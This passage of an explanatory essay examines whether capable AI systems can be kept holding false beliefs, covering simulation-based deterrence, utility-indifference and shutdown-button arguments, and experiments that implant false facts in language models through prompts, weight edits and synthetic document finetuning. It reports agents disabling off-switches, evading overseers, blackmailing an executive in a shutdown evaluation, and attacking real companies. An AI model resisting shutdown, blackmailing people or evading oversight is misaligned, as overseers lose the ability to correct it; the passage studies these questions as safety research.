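2. These mechanisms can reach the same truth by many routes. For example, one can infer the shape of the Earth from ships on the horizon, from shadows or from the orbits of the planets.
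3. To keep the system believing that the Earth is flat, someone has to block all these routes or weaken the mechanisms.
4. The system uses the same mechanisms for everything else, so either measure makes it worse at prediction in general.
5. So the better a system is at prediction, the harder it is to keep it believing that the Earth is flat.

To support the first step, they point out that even the chess computer Deep Blue could not store a reply to every position, and the world is far more complicated than chess. They also think that a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it.

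### Measuring the Earth with shadows

The Greek scholar Eratosthenes calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows more than two thousand years ago. Suppose one city lies 800 km due north of another. At noon, the Sun is directly overhead in the southern city and 7.2° away from overhead in the northern one. If the Earth is a globe and the Sun is very far away, then "up" in the two cities differs by 7.2°, which is a fiftieth of a circle. So

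circumference = 800 km × 360 / 7.2 = 40,000 km

These two shadows are also compatible with a flat Earth. The Sun would just have to be close, so that its light reached the northern city at a slant. Its height would be

800 km / tan 7.2° ≈ 6,300 km

A measurement in a third city, 4,000 km north of the first, can distinguish the two theories. The Sun should be 36° from overhead there if the Earth is a globe, and about 32° if it is flat. The actual angle is 36°, so the flat-Earther needs an excuse for the other 4°, perhaps that the air bends sunlight and makes the Sun look lower, and will need more excuses as more measurements are made.

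| Measurement | Globe | Flat Earth | Excuses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun's angle from overhead at 0 and 800 km | 0° and 7.2° | 0° and 7.2° | None |
| The same at 4,000 km | 36° | 32° | 1: the air makes the Sun look 4° lower |
| The same at 8,000 km | 72° | 52° | 2: over this distance, it looks 20° lower |
| The same at 10,000 km | 90°, on the horizon | 58°, still high in the sky | 3: over this distance, it looks 32° lower |
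| Width of the Sun at 10,000 km, compared with overhead | The same | About half | 4: something magnifies it |
| Angles of a triangle with sides of 10,000 km | 270° in total | 180° in total | 5: surveying goes wrong over long distances |

The triangle runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator, and back to the pole. It has three right angles, which no flat triangle can have.

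The excuses also conflict with other things the flat-Earther may know. Air does bend sunlight, but it makes the Sun look slightly higher, so the first excuse requires her to be wrong about optics too. If she gives each excuse an independent 10% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is one in 100,000.

However, counting like this exaggerates her difficulties, because she could replace the first three excuses with a single rule. At a distance of *d* km, the air makes the Sun look lower by

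360° × *d* / 40,000 − arctan(*d* / 6,300)

This rule gives the right answer at every distance in the table, but its first term is the prediction for a round Earth. Someone who uses the rule works out where the Sun would be if the Earth were round, then attributes the difference to the air. With similar rules for distances and sizes, she could navigate a ship or plan a satellite's orbit. But a system that worked this way would hardly count as believing in a flat Earth under the definition of belief used here for machines, because it would rely on a round Earth for every practical task.

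Yudkowsky and Soares compare the flat Earth, which is off by 4° at the third city, with a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century that nineteenth-century astronomers noticed in Mercury's orbit. Einstein later used that discrepancy to help show that Newton's theory was wrong. But for more than fifty years, many good scientists protected the theory by trying to explain the orbit in other ways, for instance by supposing that there was an undiscovered planet near the Sun. This was reasonable, because astronomers had already explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by supposing an undiscovered planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. A machine might hold on to a false theory for equally good reasons if the theory was nearly right.

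### Beliefs that are cheap to protect

The second step of the argument, that there are many routes to the truth, holds for the shape of the Earth but not for every fact. Yudkowsky himself points out that a penny on Earth exerts a minute pull on the Moon, but nobody could look at the Moon and tell whether the penny had landed heads or tails. Similarly, a machine with the wrong date for a stranger's birthday might never come across anything that contradicted it.

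It is also hard to tell in advance how closely a fact is connected to others. After Yudkowsky wrote about pebbles, a geologist told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so a geologist could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. Yudkowsky took this as more evidence that he didn't know what geologists know. But it also means that a person who lied about a driveway pebble would have got away with it. Another reader objected that electrical forces hold a pebble together, so a pebble just like it could probably exist under a different law of gravity. He thought it was easy to overestimate how much one can infer from one fact about others.

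This matters for the false beliefs that developers might want to give a machine. A false belief about how to make a weapon would probably conflict with a good deal of ordinary chemistry, so a system that was good at chemistry might correct it. The false belief that nobody monitors its reasoning conflicts with very little physics. The system could still discover the truth from an article about how AI companies work, but developers would have far fewer routes to the truth to block.

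Another difficulty for the argument is that some people do excellent science while protecting a false belief. The chemist Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing a method of copying DNA, which laboratories now use to measure HIV in patients' blood. He also denied that HIV causes AIDS. This belief was quite close to his field, but it did not stop him from being a good chemist.

One explanation is that such people know the truth at some level. *Belief in Belief* retells a story by Carl Sagan about a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they suggest listening for its breathing, he quickly says it is inaudible. He has an excuse ready before anyone carries out the test, so he seems to expect it to fail. His picture of the garage is accurate, and he presumably uses it when he parks his car.

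But a simpler explanation for many people is that their work never tests the belief. Mullis did not have to treat AIDS patients. A system that manages a warehouse could likewise believe for years that the Earth is flat without making a mistake at work. Even when the evidence is available, somebody has to look at it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that he could get what he wanted by telling blatant lies, because people rarely check.

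Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they mean a machine that is better than human scientists and works in every field. Its work would constantly involve the shape of the Earth, and it would have time to investigate anomalies. This is a fair reply, but it limits the argument to systems that work across many fields and habitually check anomalies.

They also limit their claim. They accept that a brilliant flat-Earther is possible in principle, and that a far-future civilisation that really understood minds could presumably build one. They even accept that developers might make a present-day chatbot genuinely believe the Earth is flat by training it on text in which only flat-Earthers discuss the subject. But they claim that the belief would not last as the system became better at thinking, and that nobody could make it last with anything like today's methods.

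So implanting a false belief in a current model, as several groups have tried to do, does not refute them. Evidence that more capable models are just as easy to keep deluded as less capable ones would count against them.

### Making a machine think it is in a simulation

A flat-Earther needs a new excuse for each kind of evidence, but someone who believes that the world is simulated can answer all of it by saying that a good simulation would look like the real thing. This makes it one of the easiest false beliefs to protect, which may partly explain why some AI researchers have suggested it.

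In their proposal, an AI that had passed through a series of ever larger simulations could never be sure it had reached the real world. If it later saw a chance to seize control from humans, it might suspect that its real creators were watching and would punish it. Let *s* be its probability that this is a test, *L* what it would lose if it attacked during a test, and *G* what it would gain by a successful attack in the real world. It should hold back if

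*s* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × *G*

which is the same as *s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equally large, it has to be more than 50% sure that it is being tested. If the gain is 99 times as large, it has to be more than 99% sure. A little doubt would therefore not restrain a machine that cared much more about winning than about being punished.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a very capable AI would have almost no doubt that it was in the real world rather than a simulation. The real world is large enough to contain an explanation of where the AI came from, has far more computing power than the AI needs to run, and follows simple physical laws. A simulated world is more likely to resemble a video game with an AI added to it. They also imagine a superhuman AI making a stock trade, to which people respond with a billion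 trades over the next day. Its developers could easily generate a billion fake trades, but not a billion that responded to the AI's trade as intelligently as people would.

Developers might try to interfere with the checks, for example by giving the AI a false memory of having found a huge amount of computing power. They would have to do this for every check the AI thought of, including the ones they had not anticipated. If they understood its mind well enough to do that, they could probably build an AI that they didn't need to fool.

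The AI might still worry that the whole universe was a simulation run by beings outside it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it would have no reason to think these beings cared about humans. The beings might be just as likely to punish it for sparing us. In the formula, only simulators who would punish an attack should count towards *s*, and any who would reward one offset them.

The AI knows that its own developers punish attacks in simulations, which could make punishment seem more likely than reward. But human developers can only run fairly small simulations, which are the ones the AI is best placed to rule out.

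Present systems are worse at telling a simulation from reality than Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, two models concluded that the real internet was a replica, though nobody had taken them through a series of simulations. But the incidents offer little support for the proposal, because both models then attacked real companies. Believing that it is in a simulation restrains a machine only if it expects the simulators to disapprove of the attack. These models thought they were in a hacking exercise and that the simulators wanted them to break in.

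### Leaving a gap instead of a lie

In his essay on lies, Yudkowsky mentions that keeping quiet is easier than lying. A person who says nothing about where he was last night has no story to keep straight. Likewise, a machine that has no view about a subject doesn't have to explain away evidence about it.

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers how to build such a gap into an AI. The system would not model a particular part of reality, or would do so only in a deliberately crude way, and would not try to model it better. For example, developers might forbid an AI to model human minds in detail, so that it could not work out how to manipulate its programmers.

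The difficulty is again that facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could be very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. Suppose there is a freezer there, and the AI has to forecast your electricity bill. It may not think about the basement, but it will notice that something in the house uses power at regular intervals, even when you are away. To forecast the bill well, it will have to represent how much power this unknown thing uses and when it switches on. It would then have a good description of the freezer under another name, much as the flat-Earther with the clever rule had a good description of the globe.

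His other example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is a prime number. To avoid learning this one fact, the mathematician would have to make several exceptions to ordinary arithmetic. They could not apply to 333 the rule that a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to nine. They would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, since the answer shows that 333 is not prime.

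But a practical exclusion doesn't have to be perfect. If the purpose is to stop an AI from manipulating people, it may be enough to keep its model of them too crude for that. The developers can accept worse predictions in return, such as a less accurate forecast in the electricity bill example. In 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such a limit last in a system that could change itself.

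### Acting as if a claim were false

Another approach leaves the machine's knowledge alone and changes what it cares about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how to make an agent behave as if some event could never happen, even though it knows that the event may well happen. They call this "effective disbelief". If *R* is the agent's normal reward, they replace it with

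*R*′ = *I* × *c* + (1 − *I*) × *R*

Here *I* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and *c* is a fixed number. If the event happens, the agent gets *c* whatever it has done. Its choices affect its reward only if the event does not happen, so it does whatever is best in that case. An agent that thought the event was impossible would do the same.

Suppose the event is that a fair coin lands heads. The agent can bet on tails, winning 1 point if the coin lands tails and losing 10 if it lands heads. Let *c* be 0.

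| Agent | Expected reward for betting on tails | Expected reward for not betting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5 | 0 | Doesn't bet |
| Agent that thinks heads is impossible | 1 | 0 | Bets |
| Agent with reward *R*′ | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0 | Bets |

If the coin lands heads 99% of the time, the last agent still expects 0.01 from betting and nothing from not betting, so it bets. It can truthfully answer "heads" if asked how the coin will probably land. It has no false belief that new evidence about the coin could overturn.

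The method works only if the agent can't influence the event. With these numbers, the agent gets 1 point if the coin lands tails and 0 if it lands heads, so it would tamper with the coin if it could. The developers also have to define the event precisely enough to write it into the reward.

In a more practical example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and it later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Staff check only 1% of the guests. If the robot has given a wristband wrongly, they correct the mistake and take away a point. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per guest on average, compared with about 0.5 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

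If the robot's reward counts only when staff check the guest, it behaves as if staff checked everyone. Consider a guest who looks too young, and who has a one in three chance of being an adult after all. Giving this guest a wristband has an expected value of

⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 1 = −⅓

Refusing has an expected value of 0. If the guest is an adult, the robot loses a point for the mistake but gains one when it serves the drink, so it refuses. Developers who want a machine to believe that someone is always watching could get the same behaviour from a machine that knows how rarely anyone is watching.

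However, the agent with the coin still loses 10 points every time the coin lands heads, and its new reward gives it no reason to avoid the loss. Similarly, a robot that behaved as if fires were impossible might throw out the fire extinguishers to make room for more stock, even though it knew the building could burn down.

The method also gives odd results if we apply it to the shape of the Earth. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the Earth is flat, and its reward counts only in that case. It will act as if the Earth were flat. But it has also seen photographs and measured shadows that indicate the Earth is round, so it has to explain how this evidence could exist on a flat Earth. The most probable explanation may be a conspiracy, and then the agent would act like someone who believed in one.

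*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to a system that only answers questions. Such a system might try to manipulate people through its answers, so the design rewards it only on the rare occasions when nobody sees the answer and a program later checks it against what happened. The system therefore learns to answer as if nobody will read its answers.

They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict profits as if nobody would see its predictions. *Counterfactual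 Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variation in which answers are hidden only in the world the system simulates while planning, so no one has to hide any real ones.

### From false beliefs to accepting correction

Yudkowsky and Soares extend their argument about the flat Earth. They think a capable AI is hard to keep correctable, meaning willing to let humans change its goals or switch it off, for much the same reason that it is hard to keep ignorant.

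An AI that is good at achieving goals in new situations will have general mechanisms for spotting obstacles and getting around them. The same abilities that let it cut an unnecessary middleman out of a delivery network would let it notice when its human overseers were slowing it down and work out how to avoid them. Developers could train it to dislike doing this, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to training it not to wonder about the shape of the Earth. They expect the AI's general abilities to overcome either kind of training eventually.

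Soares made a similar point earlier, in *Truth and Advantage* (2023). Deceiving its operators would often help an AI achieve its aims, and this is a fact about the world rather than about the AI. Developers can try to make it untrue, or to stop the AI from noticing it or taking advantage of it. If facts are as connected as Yudkowsky thinks, trying to stop a capable AI from noticing is not promising.

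The analogy is much weaker for stopping the AI from taking advantage. An AI that studies the world has reasons to drop a false belief about the Earth because observations conflict with it, but no observation conflicts with a wish to let humans correct it. A bookkeeper sees more ways to steal from her employer as she gets better at her job, but this knowledge doesn't make her want to steal. The dopamine drip example showed the same difference between knowing and wanting.

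Whether accepting correction makes an AI worse at achieving its goals also depends on what those goals are. An overseer who might switch the AI off is an obstacle if its only goal is to make deliveries. But if it also has the goal of keeping its overseers in charge, avoiding them would be a failure. So the analogy works best when developers give an AI a goal and then add a reluctance to disobey that conflicts with it. That reluctance is a little like a ban on asking about the Earth, because the AI always has a reason to look for a way around it.

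But it is hard to write a goal that makes an agent accept correction. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains the basic trouble. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off, which has a 50% chance of happening. It can disable the off-button, but loses 1 point for doing so. It would then get 9 points, compared with an average of 5 if it left the button alone, so it disables the button.

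The developers could compensate the agent for being switched off. With 7 points of compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 8.5, and the agent still disables it. With 10 points, leaving the button alone is worth 10, and the agent does so. With 15 points, being off is worth more to the agent than being on, so it will press the button itself.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to set the compensation automatically. Take all the possible futures that share the same history up to the moment when someone might press the button. In the ones where the button works, each outcome gets the value

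new value = old value − average value if switched off + average value if left on

Both branches then have the same average value, so before that moment the agent has no reason to make either more likely. In the example, this adds the 10 points needed. Armstrong had in mind an AI whose overseer holds a detonator, and whose goals are too complicated for humans to understand. Humans could use the method without understanding the goals, as long as they could change the AI's values in this way. He warned that a self-improving AI might undermine the arrangement, for example by placing more value on escaping in situations the arrangement didn't cover.

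Later work found other problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that calculates the compensation only once the agent reaches a point where someone could press the button, so the agent may still gain by avoiding that point. LessWrong's reference page *Utility indifference* describes another version that researchers now think is flawed. This version subtracts the value of what the agent could achieve after the button is pressed, so the agent gets more compensation when those prospects are worse.

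Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three more general theorems, suggesting that agents who meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. These theorems support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion better than the flat Earth comparison does, because they don't depend on the agent discovering anything its developers tried to hide. An agent can know all about the button from the beginning and still want to interfere with it. The theorems leave open whether developers could build a useful agent that breaks one of the conditions, and such an agent wouldn't need to be ignorant of anything either.

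## Experiments that give language models false beliefs

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the better a system is at thinking, the harder it is to keep deluded. Researchers can now test part of this claim because they have learned to implant false beliefs in language models, which they do mostly for practical reasons.

### Why anyone would delude a model

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. If researchers could make it believe that it was handling a real company's email, they could better predict how it would behave in an office. They can also implant a belief that makes misbehaviour look tempting, and see whether the model misbehaves.

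Implanted beliefs can also help test methods for inspecting models. One team gives a model a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows what the fault is, it can check whether the search worked.

Developers might also replace a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. A model that believed a useless weapon recipe would work could be safer than one that knew a real recipe but had learned to refuse requests for it.

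A model that only recites the falsehood is not much use for these purposes. In the office test, it might say the emails were real but still act as if they weren't.

### Three ways to implant a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three methods on 24 false claims, mostly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. For each claim, they prepared several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and some consequences.

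The simplest method is prompting, which puts the false claim in the instructions the model reads before a conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts for each claim, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.

Another method edits the weights directly. It treats part of the network as a lookup table, where the internal activity for a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, retrieves an answer. An editing tool finds that activity and adjusts some of the weights so that it retrieves 450°F instead of 350°F. The method works better for short facts than for stories. An edit containing only the claim that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48% doesn't identify the amendment. But if the edit includes all the background, the tool may attach the new answer to the background instead of the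 subject.

The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on a large number of invented documents:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks of ideas for each kind.
2. It writes 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, and revises them so that they state the claim clearly and agree with one another.
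3. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the target model to predict this text, as in its original training, but they don't train it to produce the marker.

The marker and the web pages are there to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on thousands of documents about a drug for a nerve disease may mention the drug when someone asks for careers advice. The model learns from them to raise the subject mainly after the marker, but it can still use the claim when a question calls for it.

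### Four grades of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Grade | Example | What the model knew already |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing about the event |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some reports of what really happened |
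| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough chemistry to find the mistake |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | A great deal of basic science |

The claim about gravity is the closest of these to the physicist's flat Earth. Gravity really falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, but under an inverse-cube law it would fall to an eighth. The length of a planet's year would then depend on its distance from the Sun in a different way. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last

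inverse-square law: 1.524^1.5 ≈ 1.88 Earth years

inverse-cube law: 1.524² ≈ 2.32 Earth years

The Martian year lasts 1.88 Earth years, so a model that can recall this figure has evidence against the implanted law, but almost no other facts depend on which golf tour Dustin Johnson joined.

The events after the end of the training data are a weak test. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false claim was often that the event hadn't happened. The model tended to find the false claim more plausible than the truth even before they trained it.

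### Does the model use the claim?

To test whether the models could do more than recite a claim, Slocum and colleagues gave them tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the cake claim, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the facts, and the scores excluded unclear answers.

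Editing the weights mostly failed to instil the false beliefs. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well, except that the egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. The false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. Another model had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When someone asked how to redesign a finance degree, it recommended courses in psychology and cited the invented research. The documents were all in English, but the false beliefs were just as strong when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

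Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. These models gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on more varied documents, but were much less likely to use the falsehood in distantly related tasks. This fits the idea that facts are connected, since a falsehood seems to need support in many contexts before a model relies on it widely.

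Others have found it harder to make models act on implanted claims. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitudes on directly related questions but not its behaviour in later tasks. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports a similar problem at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Models there could recall a claim when asked, but often ignored it while working.

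The researchers got better results by leaving out the marker, and sometimes the web pages too, and by writing documents about situations close to the test. For example, a model rewriting a web service might ignore a general statement that European regulators like cautious programming, but it is more likely to use a document about what they require of that kind of service. If a model can recall a claim but doesn't use it, the claim is not yet a belief in the sense used here, so testing the model only with questions would make the method look more successful than it is.

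### Does it survive a challenge?

A model might also use a claim but drop it when someone questions it. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told some models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked others to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

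Models given false claims in a prompt often abandoned them. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious ones, and often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented world.

The models trained on documents were probably not just pretending to believe the false claims. Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, and it gave the false answer to straightforward questions. But when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, it abandoned the claim much more readily than the models trained on documents did.

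The model trained to believe in a false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. This looks a little like Davidson's divided mind, but nothing suggests that the model had a motive for keeping the two answers apart. A simpler explanation is that training added the false law without erasing the true one, and a request for criticism made the model more likely to use the true one. By the definition used here, the model only partly believed in the inverse-cube law.

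### Do longer thinking and larger models help?

If false beliefs conflict with so much else, a model should be more likely to notice when it has longer to think. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six implanted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, or to imagine spending between five seconds and a full working day on the question. In other runs, they forced it to reason for a set number of tokens. They always told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew.

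None of this consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one chain of thought, the model recalled that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, considered both temperatures, and settled on 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true claim if the false one was egregious, but to the false claim if that was more plausible.

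However, the longest chains had only about 1,200 tokens, because after that the model began to repeat itself. The model also couldn't look things up or try experiments, as a scientist who suspected a mistake would. Slocum and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these models to question their own beliefs, and that future training might.

Larger models weren't more resistant to false beliefs either. Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the false beliefs were as strong or stronger in the larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, was among the easiest to convince, although the researchers had to train it on invented conversations instead of documents. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of new text, which would help them learn false claims as well as true ones.

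This is evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict the opposite trend. But the evidence is limited, because all of these models are weak by current standards and none was doing the kind of long scientific work in which the conflicts would matter most.

### Looking inside the network

A model could answer as if a claim were true while its internal activity still marked the claim as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most grades of claim, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were again mainly egregious claims.

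But the probes gave much the same result for claims that came from a prompt, even though the models readily abandoned those claims when challenged. So a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't firmly believe it.

Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. If the network still represented implanted falsehoods as false in some consistent way, the probe should have been able to learn it.

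The probe detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods. It missed every false event dated after the end of the training data, and three of the five dated before it. The claims it missed had apparently become indistinguishable from real knowledge, at least to this kind of probe.

The other claims were distinguishable, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected strangeness rather than disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues asked the models whether they had any surprising beliefs, many named the implanted claim. Models trained without the marker and the web pages could also sometimes name the subject when told they had recently learned something false. But they named it about as often when told they had learned something true, so they seem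 to have been responding to the subject's prominence rather than the claim's falsehood.

### A model that believes whatever is in the tag

Using synthetic documents to give a model false beliefs requires a new round of training for each belief. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false claims, on topics from the founding of companies to the behaviour of glaciers, and had language models write documents that treated each one as true. They trained the model on these documents, placing the tag with the relevant claim immediately before each one. They then put new claims in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

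An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its chain of thought. The original model, Qwen3-8B, usually accepted a claim but attributed it to the prompt, so its belief rate on simple questions was 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, then by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of claims, reaching 0.86 at 10,000.

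The beliefs were weaker when challenged. In one test, a user asked the model to reconsider and then said that authoritative references contradicted its claim. The model still held the claim after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single claim kept the claim more often.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from mentioning the tag, rewarding it for acting on the claim without naming its source. The share of conversations in which it held out rose to 55%. But they warn that this reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before. In one failed run, the model scored a perfect 1.0 for belief while writing almost no reasoning.

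As a further check, they used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into the words the network is closest to producing. At each point, they counted how many of the top ten words had meanings like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the original model read a claim in the tag, the count averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. For the model trained on documents with tags, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the tool found no sign that this model treated the false claims as false.

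This is better evidence than the answers alone, but it has another possible explanation. Training also greatly reduced the count for false statements elsewhere in the prompt. The model may have become less likely to assess whether its instructions are true, rather than coming to believe the false ones.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, seemed to believe the claims less strongly. After similar training, it acted on them about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the source in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag.

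Sutradhar and Roger then tried the method on the kind of test that these beliefs are meant to improve. The model plays an email assistant that learns from its inbox that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether it will blackmail him. The 27B model did so in 13 of 120 runs without an added claim, and in 8 of 120 when they used the tag to claim that the situation was real. The difference is too small to show that the claim had any effect. Sutradhar and Roger don't say that the model believed it, and they note that even if its behaviour had changed, it might only have been going along with what it had been told.

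### What the training damages

Højmark and Scheurer found that training on documents can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. Some of their models sometimes failed to end a reply and continued with random text or something like a web page. This affected between 2% and 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b, but almost none from Kimi K2.5. After a reader asked about general ability, Højmark and Scheurer ran two standard tests on some of their models and reported lower scores.

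One cause may be that the documents come at the end of training, after the model has learned to hold a conversation. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a way round this called grafting. Researchers train an early version of the model, which has only learned to predict text, on the false documents. They then add the resulting changes to the finished model:

new weights = finished model's weights + α × changes learned by the early version

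Here α, normally 1, sets the strength of the implanted belief. Researchers can also train a model on the documents early and then repeat the later stages of training. A researcher who replied to Højmark and Scheurer said that a model trained this way acted on the false information and was as capable as one not trained on it.

Damage to a model's sense of what is real is harder to notice. Sutradhar and Roger measured it with a test devised by Peter Nutter and colleagues. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

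*p* = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

from the probabilities of the next word. The list included 24 real things, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 matching inventions that no model could have read about, such as the mineral "orrenite". The difference between the two averages shows how well a model tells them apart.

| Model | Average *p* for real things | Average *p* for inventions | Difference |
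|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe claims in the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models trained on one false claim became much more willing to accept that an unfamiliar name belonged to something real, but they did not start to doubt real things. They could still recognise famous fictions such as Hogwarts fairly well, with a difference of 0.925 compared with 0.992 for the original model. Training on thousands of confidently written documents about something that doesn't exist may have taught them that unfamiliar things usually exist.

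Sutradhar and Roger's own model did better, perhaps because they had mixed true claims and ordinary instructions into its training. Neither kind of training noticeably lowered scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage. However, the test of reality is based on a single word and gives the model no chance to reason, and a model that could reason first might reject orrenite.

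The damage does not seem to extend to everything the model knows. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that probes of another small model, Llama-3 8B, found its unrelated beliefs largely stable. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a network's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A very capable model might one day use these traces to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

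### Which falsehoods were cheap

The documents for one false claim cost Slocum and colleagues about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. Ten thousand documents were enough to produce a strong belief in the more plausible claims, but belief in the egregious ones kept getting stronger with more. When they trained a model on 2,000 documents many times over instead of 40,000 documents once, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell.

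The probability the original model gave a claim was the best predictor of how well the claim could be implanted, accounting for around 60% of the variation on most measures. This partly supports the argument that facts are connected. The false law of gravity conflicts with much more of what a model knows than the golfer's decision does, and it was harder to implant and easier to dislodge. But even the egregious claims were easier to implant than the argument might suggest, since models used some of them in calculations.

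Language models also readily produce excuses for a false belief. Sutradhar and Roger told one of their models that Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and then asked why Apple's own history puts the company's founding in California in 1976. The model replied that Apple had rebranded its California offices as its headquarters in 2006, which had confused people, and it supplied a street address in Seattle. A careful reasoner would have reason to avoid such an excuse, because it adds claims that need checking. The model could not check them in that conversation and had not been trained to try.

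The training that implants these beliefs also bypasses the model's judgement. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A Bayesian who trusted the notice would learn almost nothing from the document. When asked, the models could recognise that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training without the notice, and only egregious claims were implanted less well. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing the technique made no difference.

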